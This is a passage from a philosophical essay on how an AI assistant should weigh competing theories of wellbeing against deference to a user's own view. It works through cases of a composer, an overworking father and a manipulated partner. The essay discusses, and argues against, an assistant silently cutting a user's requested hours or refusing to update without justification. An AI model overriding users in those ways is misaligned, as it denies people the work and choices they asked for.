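The rule can take this into account, because choice-worthiness includes moral reasons as well as her wellbeing. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.5 that it would wrong Ines by planning her life around a standard she doesn't share, and that this wrong would be as serious as a loss of *k* points of wellbeing. Moving home scores 0.9 points higher than the opera, so the opera wins if 0.5*k* is greater than 0.9, that is, if *k* is greater than 1.8. MacAskill and Ord's rule can therefore lead to the same plan as deference. But it treats Ines's authority as one more quantity, which a large enough gain in wellbeing could outweigh.

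Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) offers a counterexample to expected-value rules that concerns attitudes to risk. Dietrich's *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (2019) gives an example of how this problem can arise. Suppose you have equal credence in two cautious theories, which both value a gamble at less than the average value of its outcomes. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option is a coin toss between an outcome both theories value at 4 and one both value at 0. Because they are cautious, both theories value the coin toss at only 1. The usual expected-value rule therefore values the coin toss at 1 and the certain outcome at 2, although each option has an even chance of being worth nothing.

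So a person who is certain that caution is correct would be cautious about coin tosses but not about theories. Dietrich describes other versions of the rule "maximise expected value", including one that values both options at 1. He proves that all the versions always agree only if you are certain that the correct theory values every gamble at the average of its outcomes. Otherwise, the rule doesn't yet specify what to do.

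This matters more when the chooser acts for someone else, because many people are more careful with another person's life than with their own. A doctor who would risk an experimental treatment herself may hesitate to choose it for a patient. Under the usual rule, she can't apply the same care to the possibility that she has the wrong theory of the patient's good. In Ines's case, even a very cautious assistant would still help her move home, because the lowest score for that option is 5, compared with 4 for the job and 3 for the opera.

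But perhaps the assistant should use Ines's attitude to risk instead. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three positions on choosing for someone else: we may use any reasonable attitude to risk, we must use a particular one, or we must defer to theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Lara Buchak defends deference when the person's attitude is known, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious for someone than they would be for themselves. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen describes a view that combines deference when we know the person's attitude with caution when we don't.

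Nicholas Makins argues for deference in medicine in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*. According to a reply, *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy* (2023), he thinks that if autonomy and beneficence support deferring to patients' values, they also support deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. The attitudes that count are higher-order ones, roughly how patients feel about their own boldness or caution. Suppose a user, Ines, is desperate for certainty but wishes she weren't. On Makins's view, an assistant should give more weight to her wish than to her desperation.

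Ines might even say that she would rather live by her own view of her good and be wrong than have someone hedge on her behalf. That is an attitude to risk, but to choose the opera, the assistant has to adopt her view of her good as well as that attitude. Even the boldest possible rule, which judges each option by its highest score on any theory, would leave all three options tied at 8.

Developers also face a risk that individual users don't. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses artificial agents that make risky choices as moral proxies for people. If a company's assistant makes a million factual gambles for a million users, the good and bad luck will largely average out. But if the company builds in hedonism and hedonism is false, the assistant applies the wrong standard to every user, so the errors won't average out. Deferring to users spreads this risk, because their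 views differ and are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

### Comparing scales between theories

The calculations so far assume that a point on the hedonist scale is worth the same as a point on the others. Suppose instead that a hedonist point is worth twice as much. The hedonist scores become 16, 6 and 12, and the expected values become 8.8 for the job, 6.6 for the opera and 8.7 for moving home. The job now ranks first, although the credences and each theory's ranking of the options are unchanged.

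Adding the same number to all the hedonist scores would make no difference, because the expected-value rule depends only on the gaps between options. Multiplying them all by the same number changes those gaps and can change the result. The move home wins if the multiplier is between 0.25 and 1.875. Above that range the job wins, and below it the opera does. A developer could therefore get any of the three answers by changing the multiplier, which nobody knows how to measure. The range is fairly wide, so a rough comparison might be enough for Ines, but the developer would still have to justify it.

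MacAskill and Ord argue that some comparisons between theories are easy. For example, utilitarianism and an otherwise identical theory that gives no value to Richard Nixon's wellbeing obviously agree about how much everyone else's wellbeing matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the common-ground approach. It could work for hedonism and an objective list that includes pleasure, if both give an hour of pleasure the same value and the list adds friendship and achievement. It is harder to apply to desire theory. A desire theorist may agree that Ines benefits from a pleasant evening, but only because she wanted one, and would assign no value to an equally pleasant evening she didn't want.

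Another approach assumes a single scale of value and treats each theory as a claim about where options belong on it. Ines's assistant would then be unsure where the opera belongs, as one can be unsure of someone's height. This makes the arithmetic meaningful, but it doesn't explain how anyone could discover that hedonists and desire theorists are using the same scale.

A third approach gives each theory equal influence before applying the credences. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. If the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10, the job, the opera and the move home score 10, 0 and 6 on hedonism; 0, 10 and 2.5 on desire theory; and 0, 5 and 10 on the objective list. Their expected values are 4, 4.5 and 6.15, so the move home ranks first. Doubling the original hedonist scores no longer changes the result.

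Lockhart's method exaggerates trivial differences. If Ines is choosing between two brands of coffee, a hedonist may think that one is noticeably better for her, while an objective-list theorist sees almost no difference. The method treats the choice as equally important on both theories. Because it rescales the theories for each decision, it can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead propose giving each theory's scores the same variance across all possible options. This requires weighting infinitely many possible lives, and there may be no principled way to do that.

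Some theories may only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill recommends a variant of the Borda rule from voting theory. In a simple Borda count with three options, an option gets 2 points from a theory that ranks it first, 1 for second place and none for third, and we weight the points by the credences. The move home wins with 1.3 points, against 0.9 for the opera and 0.8 for the job. However, the assistant can change the winner by suggesting plans that nobody should choose. If it adds two slightly worse ways of writing the opera to the list, first place is worth 4 points, and the opera beats the move home by 2.9 to 2.7.

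Comparisons between theories are most dangerous when one theory makes the stakes enormous. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.01 in the view that missing daily worship is a catastrophe for anyone, and that this view scores any such life at −1,000. If the opera would leave Ines no time for worship, that credence lowers the opera's expected value by about 10 points, more than enough to rule it out. MacAskill and Ord discuss a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, where an infinite penalty can leave the expected value of every option undefined. They reply, correctly, that small chances of enormous gains and losses are also a problem for decisions about ordinary facts, but this doesn't help an assistant that has to plan for Ines now.

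Full deference avoids all of this. The opera is at the top of Ines's own ranking, and multiplying her scores by any positive number doesn't change that. The assistant may still need to know how strongly she prefers one option to another, for example if she might not finish the opera. But it can ask her, and it doesn't have to compare her answer with a hedonist's.

### Mixed rules

A developer may think that Ines's view matters a lot but shouldn't settle everything. One compromise is to give her own scores a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the expected values the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The totals for the two leading options are

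opera: 9*w* + 5.4(1 − *w*) = 5.4 + 3.6*w*

move home: 4*w* + 6.3(1 − *w*) = 6.3 − 2.3*w*.

The weighted rule favors the opera once *w* exceeds 0.9/5.9, or about 0.15. This threshold is low, but the rule brings back the problem of scales, so the threshold doesn't show that anyone who takes Ines's view at all seriously should help with the opera. If we double the hedonist scores, the threshold rises to about 0.30. If we instead halve Ines's scores, it rises to about 0.26. Some people use the whole of a ten-point scale and others avoid its ends, so two users who care equally about their plans could get different amounts of influence.

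The assistant could instead use Ines's view only to break near-ties, letting it decide among the options whose expected value is within some margin of the highest. The opera is 0.9 points behind the move home. With a margin of 1 point, the opera qualifies and she gets it. With a margin of 0.5, the move home is the only option left, so her view makes no difference. The margin should depend on how accurate the scores are. No one could estimate the value of two years of Ines's life to within a point, so treating 0.9 as a near-tie seems reasonable. But with scores this rough, many important decisions would count as near-ties, and the rule would work much like deference.

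A third compromise is to defer unless some theory gives the user's choice a very low score. If the floor is 2, the assistant may help with the opera, because its lowest score is 3, on hedonism. Whether a developer should want such a floor depends on how it should treat self-destructive choices. The rule gives each theory a veto, however low the credence in it. If the poverty were severe enough to reduce the hedonist score to 1, the assistant would stop deferring, even though the opera scores 8 and 6 on the other two theories. The floor's effect also depends on how each theory's scores are scaled. Halving all the hedonist scores would reduce the opera's to 1.5 and block it, even though the user's life would be no worse.

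### Her view as evidence and as authority

The weighted rule doesn't explain why Ines's view deserves any weight. Her view may be evidence of what is good for her, in which case it belongs in the sum, with a weight that depends on how reliable she is. Or she may have authority over the question, in which case her view determines which standard to use before anyone adds anything up, however reliable she is. A court weighs a witness's testimony against the other evidence. But when a client tells her lawyer to accept a settlement, he doesn't treat the instruction as evidence about whether settling is wise. He can advise against it, but he then has to carry it out.

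Whether Ines's view counts as evidence or has authority matters if the assistant becomes much more confident of hedonism. Suppose it raises its credence to 0.9 and gives each of the other theories 0.05. The expected values are now 7.6 for the job, 3.4 for the opera and 6.05 for moving home. With *w* at 0.3, the weighted rule now picks the job instead of the opera. That change is correct if her view is evidence, since strong evidence can outweigh weaker evidence. If she has authority, the assistant can tell her about its new confidence but may not change the plan. Even then, her reports of facts, such as how she felt last winter, are only evidence.

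The weighted rule may also count Ines's wishes twice, first through desire theory, where they are the main reason the opera scores 8, and again through *w*. If we remove desire theory and divide its credence between the other two theories in proportion to their existing credences, the expected values are about 6.3 for the job, 4.3 for the opera and 6.9 for moving home. Ines's view then needs a weight of about 0.34 for the rule to select the opera, more than twice the original threshold.

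MacAskill and Ord make a similar complaint about critics who reject their rule because it demands too much of people. They think that if demandingness counts against a moral theory, it should lower our credence in that theory, and that holding it against the decision rule as well would be double counting. Likewise, someone who accepts desire theory because a person's good must appeal to that person has already used this reason to set the credences, so using it again to justify a high *w* would give it too much influence.

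The complaint about double counting fails if Ines's view gets its weight from her authority to choose. An office manager might give an employee the desk by the window both because she would enjoy it and because he promised that she could choose. He has two separate reasons and counts each of them once. Full deference avoids double counting wherever the weight comes from, because it never adds Ines's view to the theories.

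### Users who are unsure themselves

Suppose Ines is unsure of her own view. She tells the assistant that she is 50 per cent confident that achievement matters in the way she has described, 30 per cent confident in something like the objective list, because her mother may be right about family, and 20 per cent confident that feeling well is all that matters. The assistant can still defer to her by using her credences as the weights. The expected values are then 4.3 for the job, 6.9 for the opera and 5.6 for moving home, so it should help with the opera. If her confidence in her view of achievement fell below about 32 per cent, and the other two views stayed in the same proportion, moving home would have a higher expected value than the opera.

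This is the same arithmetic that MacAskill and Ord recommend for Rebecca, but here the assistant does it for the user with the user's own numbers. The result still depends on the scales used, though Ines can help set them. The assistant might ask her how many comfortable months she would give up to finish an act if she is right about achievement, and how many evenings with her family would make up for losing a comfortable month if her mother is right. Few people could answer precisely, but a rough answer from Ines would be better than a developer's guess because the assistant is trying to apply her standard.

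She may also reject the expected-value rule. Some people would rather commit to the view they find most convincing than hedge, and a composer who hedges might never finish anything. If Ines has thought about this, the assistant should follow her preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a possible regress in which people who need a rule for acting when they are unsure about values also need one for when they are unsure about the rules, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of finding such rules. Andrew Sepielli replies that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be better even if one can't account for all of it. An assistant can ask Ines once how she wants to handle her doubts and stop there.

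If a user has no view of her own good and asks only for whatever is really good for her, the assistant has to use its own credences. If her options had the same scores as Ines's, the expected-value rule would pick the move home, and this wouldn't override any view of hers. The assistant should still tell her how much the answer depends on the scales.

### Hersch's intermediate account

Hersch, who doubts that one can do without theories of wellbeing, proposes a compromise that doesn't require credences. He keeps the core commitment of each family of theories and drops the details that its defenders added to deal with counterexamples. He takes the core of mental-state theories, such as hedonism, to be that only experiences contribute to wellbeing, and the core of desire theories to be that only things the person endorses contribute. Objective-list theories are harder to summarise because they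 have so little in common, so Hersch settles on the requirement that whatever contributes must exist or happen. Combining the three, he treats wellbeing as consisting of endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences of real things that the person approves of.

Hersch compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes basketball because it has a ball, another likes tennis because there is no physical contact, and the third likes relay races because they involve teams. They can agree on volleyball. He offers his account as a guide for public policy and doesn't claim that it is the truth about wellbeing. He thinks an account can be useful for policy even if it misses much of what the full theories capture.

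The account fits some of Ines's situation well. Endorsement is broader than desire, so a month of composing can count towards her wellbeing if she approves of spending it that way, even when she doesn't want to work. If the assistant invented admiring reviews to cheer her up, her pleasure in them wouldn't count, because the admiration wouldn't be real.

But the account can conflict with Ines's view elsewhere. Hersch accepts that a researcher whose work leads to a cure gains no wellbeing from this achievement if she never finds out about it. Ines might think that her life would go better if an orchestra abroad performed her overture, even if she never heard about it. An assistant that deferred to her would then count the performance as a benefit, but one that used Hersch's account would not.

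The account also doesn't rank her three options. Each would give her some real experiences that she approves of: pleasant days at the office, a finished scene, or Sunday lunch with her family. Hersch's requirements determine which of these count, but not how much. That may be enough for a government deciding which things to care about, but Ines has to choose between the options. Hersch suggests that the most promising measure would be an index with a component for each requirement, but leaves building one to others. To rank the opera against the move home, the index would need weights, so someone would first have to decide how much her approval of a month counts compared with how the month feels.

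## When the user's conception is incoherent or keeps changing

An assistant can fully defer to a user's view only if she has one, as Ines has so far. Many users' views are less orderly. A person may hold values that she can't realise together, act against the values she professes, or value one thing in January and another in June. Usually, such a fault leaves the assistant without a clear instruction but doesn't take away the user's authority over her own good. Only if it did would the assistant be justified in concluding that it has nothing to defer to and falling back on its own theory of wellbeing.

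### What each fault takes away

Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, describes Bob, whose main values are meaningful work and family life. The two compete for his time, so he can't have as much of both as he would like. A house buyer who wants four bedrooms, a large garden and a small mortgage has the same kind of problem. Her estate agent has to let her decide which one to give up, by asking her or showing her some houses.

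Some conflicts between a person's desires would remain however much time they had. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A visitor with one day in a town has to choose between a hike and a concert, but with two days would happily do both. An aspiring vegetarian who still craves meat has a deeper conflict, because she endorses a view on which the pleasure of eating it shouldn't count at all. Callard thinks deliberation can't settle such a conflict, since each outlook leaves out the other's reasons. The vegetarian still has authority over what she eats, but an assistant would misunderstand her if it weighed taste against principle for her, as if she were choosing between a hike and a concert.

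Conduct that contradicts a stated value is harder to interpret. Suppose a man says music matters a great deal to him, but he falls asleep at concerts. He may be wrong about himself, or too tired to do what he values. He may also be what Callard calls an aspirant, someone trying to acquire a value he doesn't yet fully grasp. His conduct is evidence about which of these is true, but what he said still counts.

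People who change their minds about what is good for them don't lose the authority to decide it. Lang points out that people may revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent. But it is hard for the assistant to tell whether the user has changed her mind or is only having a bad week.

If people lost authority over their own good by being inconsistent, hardly anyone would have any. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it, and $3.12 among those choosing between the mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong or entitle the experimenters to set the price themselves.

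### The Bernheim–Rangel rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for ranking options, where possible, from a person's inconsistent choices. Under this rule, *x* is better for her than *y*, written *xP\*y*, if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This must hold in every situation that offers both options, whatever the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the setting, such as the order of a list, that may affect her choice but don't bear on how good the options are.

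Suppose that over several months the assistant repeatedly asks Ines to choose among her three options. She picks the opera when rested and the job when tired. She never picks the move home, and she would reject it if the only alternative were the opera or the job. The opera and the job are then both better than the move home. Neither is better than the other, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. So the assistant can drop the move home, even though its expected value was highest on the assistant's own credences, but it still doesn't know whether to plan for the opera or the job.

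If Ines's choices are consistent within each state, the rule gives the same result as treating rested Ines and tired Ines as two people and calling a plan better only when both prefer it. Bernheim and Rangel don't have to assume she really has two selves.

The result depends on what she would choose from fewer options. Perhaps tired Ines would move home if her only other option were the opera. The rule would still exclude moving home while the job was available, because the job would still beat it. But if her employer closed, the rule would no longer exclude moving home.

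The rule can also work when choices are circular. Suppose Ines picks the opera over the job, the job over the move home, and the move home over the opera, but picks the opera when offered all three. She never chooses the job when the opera is available, so the opera is better than the job. Likewise, the job is better than the move home. The opera and the move home are unranked, since she has chosen each over the other. The opera is therefore the only option with nothing ranked above it.

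Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never cycles, provided the person would choose something from every finite set of options. It also never rules out an option that she would choose from the set on offer, and no other relation with that property ranks more pairs. The drawback of this caution is that extra data can only remove rankings. If Ines picks the move home on one strange evening, when the job and the opera are both available, the relation no longer excludes the move.

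Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. If tired Ines picks the job because she has forgotten she could take unpaid leave, the assistant can set that choice aside, but the choice counts if she remembers everything and simply dreads the cold flat.

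Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to a person's welfare, and her tiredness can be relevant in the same way. Their test is roughly whether the condition would remain if someone else made the choice for her. Exhaustion during the second winter passes this test, so it belongs in the description of the opera, but exhaustion on the evening she decides does not. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment that separates hunger when choosing from hunger when eating. Workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, more often picked an unhealthy one, whatever time of day it would arrive.

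Bernheim and Rangel doubt that people can settle conflicts between their choices by choosing which ones count. When someone chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment, any decision about which one counts also has to be made in advance, so it isn't neutral. Ines would face this problem if she decided, while rested, that only her rested choices count.

An assistant that defers to Ines can also ask for her reasons. If she says when tired that the opera would be worth it but she can't face it, her conception of her good hasn't changed, and her choice shows how much she can bear. If she says that only tiredness lets her see how vain the project is, her conception of her good when tired really does conflict with the one she holds otherwise.

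### Asking an ideal adviser

A more ambitious repair relies on what Ines would want if she knew more and reasoned better, instead of on her actual choices. Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes the question as what one's fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", would have one pursue. The adviser wants things for the actual person, so a fully informed Ines might want the actual Ines to take a course in orchestration even though she has no use for one herself.

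This could settle the dispute between rested and tired Ines, since the adviser would know exactly how the second winter and a premiere feel. But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because what people are able to value depends in part on the limits to their knowledge that such accounts remove. A woman who has always lived in one village may love it partly because she has known nowhere else. An adviser with vivid knowledge of many other lives couldn't love the village in that way, so it is unclear how she could judge what it is worth to the woman.

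Rosati questions the adviser's authority. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu explains Rosati's argument that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so mishandle questions about what kind of person to be. Suppose Ines wants to stop measuring herself against her rival. An adviser built from her present motives, including envy, might tell her how to win. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser has them too. That is true, but it doesn't alone explain why Ines's ideal should prevail over her envy.

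There is also more than one way to idealise a person. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several procedures, including full information, the removal of biases, and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. One procedure might favour what Ines wants when she is rested and another what she wants when she is tired, in which case the answer would depend on who chooses the procedure.

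Infante and colleagues doubt that people who choose inconsistently have hidden, consistent preferences to find. They argue that behavioural economists who "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of psychological error are assuming an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences are already complete and consistent. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do, but he may not be able to work out by reasoning how to trade one against the other. If he can't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe would have no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

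They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for an identical energy supply. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) defends purification by questioning the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, can support purification without an inner agent. But attitudes can fit together in more than one way. Ines would be consistent whether she always chose the opera or always chose the job.

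A modest version of idealisation survives these objections. The assistant can correct Ines's facts and arithmetic, which is about as far as Haybron and Tiberius's test of moderately informed consent goes. If it went much further, it would be inventing an idealised Ines and using her supposed views to tell the real Ines what to do.

### Tiberius's alternative

Tiberius also rejects full information as the standard for improving people's values. On her value-fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they pursue and fulfil their values, provided that the values suit them emotionally, that they can realise them together, and that they see them as making their life go well. The best life for them is the one in which they pursue and fulfil such values to the greatest extent over time.

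On this theory, a person's values can be faulty only by standards she already accepts. Tiberius imagines Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, though she has no talent for it. A friend could help her find an art she is better at, or see the creative side of something else she does well. Both suggestions start from what Jane cares about. Bob doesn't have to abandon his job or his family either. He would probably fulfil his values better with a moderate amount of both, because working all the time brings diminishing returns and would damage his health and enjoyment, which he also values.

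Tiberius thinks each person has many possible lives that are roughly equally good, rather than a single best one, and that the set changes as choices close some options and open others. This makes the assistant's task easier, because it can look for improvements without first identifying an ideal life. Ines, for example, might take unpaid leave to write the first act, or keep two days a week free of work. Her choices would also conflict less if she were tired less often.

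Value fulfilment is itself a theory of wellbeing that a hedonist would reject. An assistant can use its method without accepting the theory, since anyone whose aims conflict has a reason to want them to fit together better.

According to Tiberius, a helper may discount a person's present values altogether if the values are truly harmful, the person could change them, the helper has a suitable relationship with her, and the helper is well placed to judge all this. A suitable relationship depends on trust, intimacy, skill in communication and how closely their lives are intertwined. The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. An assistant may have years of Ines's messages, but it doesn't share her life or live with the consequences of its advice. It can meet the conditions for making a suggestion much more easily than those for overriding her.

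Even suggestions can go wrong. Joe, another of Tiberius's examples, is a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. Tiberius would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or he may not care much about romance. The advice might also convince him that the friend who gave it has never understood his faith.

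### The Anchoring Problem

Helping a user by her own standards requires knowing which standards she holds now. Lang asks whether personalised AI advisers, which aim to help people live by their own values, should "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever the user currently values, or "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with. He calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that never adjusted would hold a woman of fifty to what she thought at thirty, but constant adjustment would mean changing plans because of one bad mood.

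Lang imagines an adviser that has one model of who its user is and another of who she wants to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals when a host offers her meat, and she answers that they aren't her ideals. The adviser's model of who she wants to become may have been wrong, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the ideals but disown them because they have become hard to live up to. Saying she never cared about vegetarianism suggests a faulty model, and saying she no longer cares suggests a change, but she could say either as an excuse.

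Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what she felt when it gave the advice, or whether she has met demands in the past that seemed too hard at the time. She has to defend the claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. By default, the adviser sides with the outlook she has endorsed on reflection, but it can't always do so, because people sometimes act better than their principles. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

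Suppose that in February, after a week of bad sleep, Ines says she is finished with composing and asks the assistant to accept a permanent office contract for her. She said the same last February, and by April she was composing again and felt she had let herself down. Lang counts this feeling of self-betrayal as evidence of weak will. Now suppose instead that her attention has shifted over a year from her opera to her pupils, and that when the assistant mentions the opera, it feels to her like someone else's project. This estrangement suggests a real change. Neither sign is conclusive, since Huck Finn also feels guilty when he helps Jim escape.

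Co-reasoning is a sensible way for an assistant to decide what to believe about Ines, but a doubtful way to decide what to do. Lang's adviser holds users to account by "refusing revision or realignment without dialectical support". But a competent adult doesn't owe her software an explanation, so if Ines declines to discuss the matter and the assistant keeps booking her composing hours, it is overriding her. The policy would favour articulate users over people who know they have changed but can't say why. Lang defers the case of users with little self-insight, or little capacity for long discussion, to future work. He also reports no test of whether an assistant can tell excuses from changes of mind, and the assistant's questions might push Ines towards an answer.

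The assistant would do better to keep a record that Ines may still value the opera, remind her once of last April, and suggest that she wait a day before signing a contract that would be hard to undo. If she still wants to sign, it should help her.

### Transformative experiences

Lang allows that a transformative experience can justify a radical change in the adviser's models. The term comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who uses it for experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example.

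If Ines adopts a child halfway through the opera, she may soon care more about the child than about the score. The change is abrupt and large, and she might struggle to explain it, but its cause is obvious and likely to last, so the assistant should plan by her new values. Tiberius thinks that once people have children, all of the best lives open to them almost certainly require their children to be healthy and happy, even if some of their best lives beforehand would have been childless.

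It is harder to know what to do if Ines asks beforehand whether to adopt. Her present values might count against it, because having a child could mean giving up the opera, but with the values she would have afterwards, she might be glad she gave it up. Choosing between her latest and her earlier values doesn't help, because she doesn't yet have the values she would have as a parent. An ideal adviser would need to know what being this child's parent is like, which Ines can't find out in advance.

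The assistant can tell her how other parents describe the change. It can also ask whether she wants to become someone who might care less about opera, which she can answer without predicting her feelings. If she says yes, deferring to her means helping her adopt, even though she ranks achievement first today.

### A father who plans seventy-hour weeks

Tomas has two children, who are in bed by eight. He tells an assistant that his family comes first, and in the same message asks for a timetable with seventy hours of work a week until the end of March.

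The assistant could write exactly the schedule he asked for and say nothing more. He would work from seven in the morning until nine at night, Monday to Friday, and have his weekends free. But he would leave before the children woke and get home after they were asleep, so he wouldn't see them awake on any weekday. He may not have realized this. The assistant would know what he cares about most and still leave out the fact that bears on it most directly.

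The assistant could instead correct Tomas silently, by scheduling fifty-five hours, keeping most evenings free and presenting the result as his full timetable. Suppose he took the extra shifts to pay off mortgage arrears. He would then be fifteen hours short every week, and his family could lose its home. This is internal paternalism in Ben-Moshe's sense, because the assistant acted on his own value, but it guessed wrong about how he meant to act on it. Even if it had guessed right, the silent correction would be unjustified by London and Heidari's conditions, because the assistant could have told him what it had noticed.

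Or the assistant could point out the conflict. It gives him the seventy-hour timetable, notes that he wouldn't see the children awake on weekdays, and asks whether he has already accepted that or wants to protect particular evenings. It should send the timetable with the question so that he doesn't have to justify himself to get help. It also shouldn't accuse him of contradicting himself, because his family may be the reason he works those hours.

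Tomas replies that it is. The overtime will clear the arrears by the end of March, and he and his wife have agreed to it. But he had forgotten that his daughter swims on Wednesdays at half past five, and he has promised to watch. The assistant ends Wednesday's work at five and moves the other four hours to Saturday morning. He still works seventy hours, with four days of fourteen, one of ten and one of four. The assistant couldn't have found this plan without asking, because it didn't know about the swimming.

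If he had said that his manager asked for the hours and he agreed without thinking, the assistant could have offered to draft a message asking for fewer. If he had said that he only wanted the timetable, it should have dropped the subject. But if he comes back in April and asks for another three months at seventy hours, the assistant has a new reason to ask, because he had said the long weeks would be over by then.

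## When the user's conception has been manipulated or shaped by bad conditions

Marta tells the assistant that she needs no friends, and asks it to turn down an invitation from a woman she has known since school. She has said the same thing for three years, and her view is coherent. But before she met her partner, she saw friends every week. He sulked whenever she went out, told her that her friends laughed at her, and praised her for not needing them. If the assistant defers to her, it may be carrying out his plan for her life.

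The best argument for deference was that people have authority over their own affairs. Marta's partner may already have taken over some of her affairs, but the assistant would take over more of them if it decided to disregard what she says.

Bad conditions can shape a user's conception of their good without anyone intending it. Poverty or discrimination, for example, can lead people to want less. Philosophers call a preference formed by adjusting to bad or restricted conditions an adaptive preference. An assistant can also change what its user values, and its developer controls that influence, whereas it can't control a jealous partner or a poor district. Haybron and Tiberius expressly set adaptive preferences aside, so their case for pragmatic subjectivism doesn't cover what a helper should do about them.

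### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that people adapt in this way without noticing, and that the change relieves the frustration of wanting something they can't have. He contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's own desires. For example, after a factory closes, one worker might gradually stop wanting a job because wanting it hurts, while his neighbour accepts that the jobs are gone and sets out to enjoy gardening. Both end up content without work, but only the gardener chose to become so. If a new depot opens and the first man applies the same day, that suggests his indifference depended on having no options, but this evidence wasn't available before the depot opened.

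The economist Amartya Sen argued against judging how well off people are by their satisfaction or desires, because people who have been deprived for a long time often adapt by learning to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems attainable. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen didn't think the widows were healthier. A doctor can check what people report about their health, but nobody can check in the same way whether someone's life is going as well as they say.

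Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and regarded this as simply how things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain central capabilities for every citizen, including those who haven't learned to want them, though adults remain free not to use them. An assistant that followed Nussbaum would tell Jayamma about training and equal pay, but wouldn't apply for a better job on her behalf.

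In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader accepts that some preferences are bad for the people who have them and that bad conditions help to explain them. But she warns against inferring from this that deprived people can't judge their own good. A woman who seems to care little about her own interests may be making the best bargain she can. If Jayamma's employer would dismiss any woman who complained, her silence might protect the income she cares about most. She might also resent the pay and accept the rest. Khader therefore wants helpers to work out with people which of their preferences they would give up under better conditions.

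Her warning applies especially to an assistant, because it sees only what a user types. If it treated every modest ambition from a poor user as an adaptive preference, it would correct poor users while deferring to rich ones. It can instead treat hardship as a reason to ask what someone would want if their wages, childcare or bus fare were different.

### Two tests of whether a value is one's own

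Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* suggests testing a value by whether the person now endorses it. He describes an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. The craving is in some sense foreign to the addict, because he doesn't identify with it. Frankfurt later added that it doesn't matter what caused someone to identify with a desire.

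Marta passes the test of present endorsement because she thinks she is right not to need friends. On some evenings she misses the woman from school, and is ashamed of it. The test therefore treats her indifference, but not her longing, as her own, and her partner would say the same. Still, an assistant can apply the test without knowing a user's history, and the test protects people who have come to love something for bad reasons.

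In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman asks how the person acquired the value. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and unimpaired. Marta would presumably have resisted if she had known at the time that her partner invented the mockery to keep her at home. If so, the value isn't her own by Christman's test.

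But suppose she learns the truth and says she is glad he did it. Christman's test then depends on whether three years with this man have impaired her reflection. They may have, but a helper who can say "you only think so because of him" can dismiss anything she says.

The 1991 test also seems too strict for a pianist whose father locked her in with the piano. She would have resisted if she could, but she now loves music and wouldn't give it up. Christman handles her case better in his later work, where he asks whether a person who reflected on how they came to hold a value would feel alienated from the value itself. The pianist can hate what her father did without feeling alienated from music.

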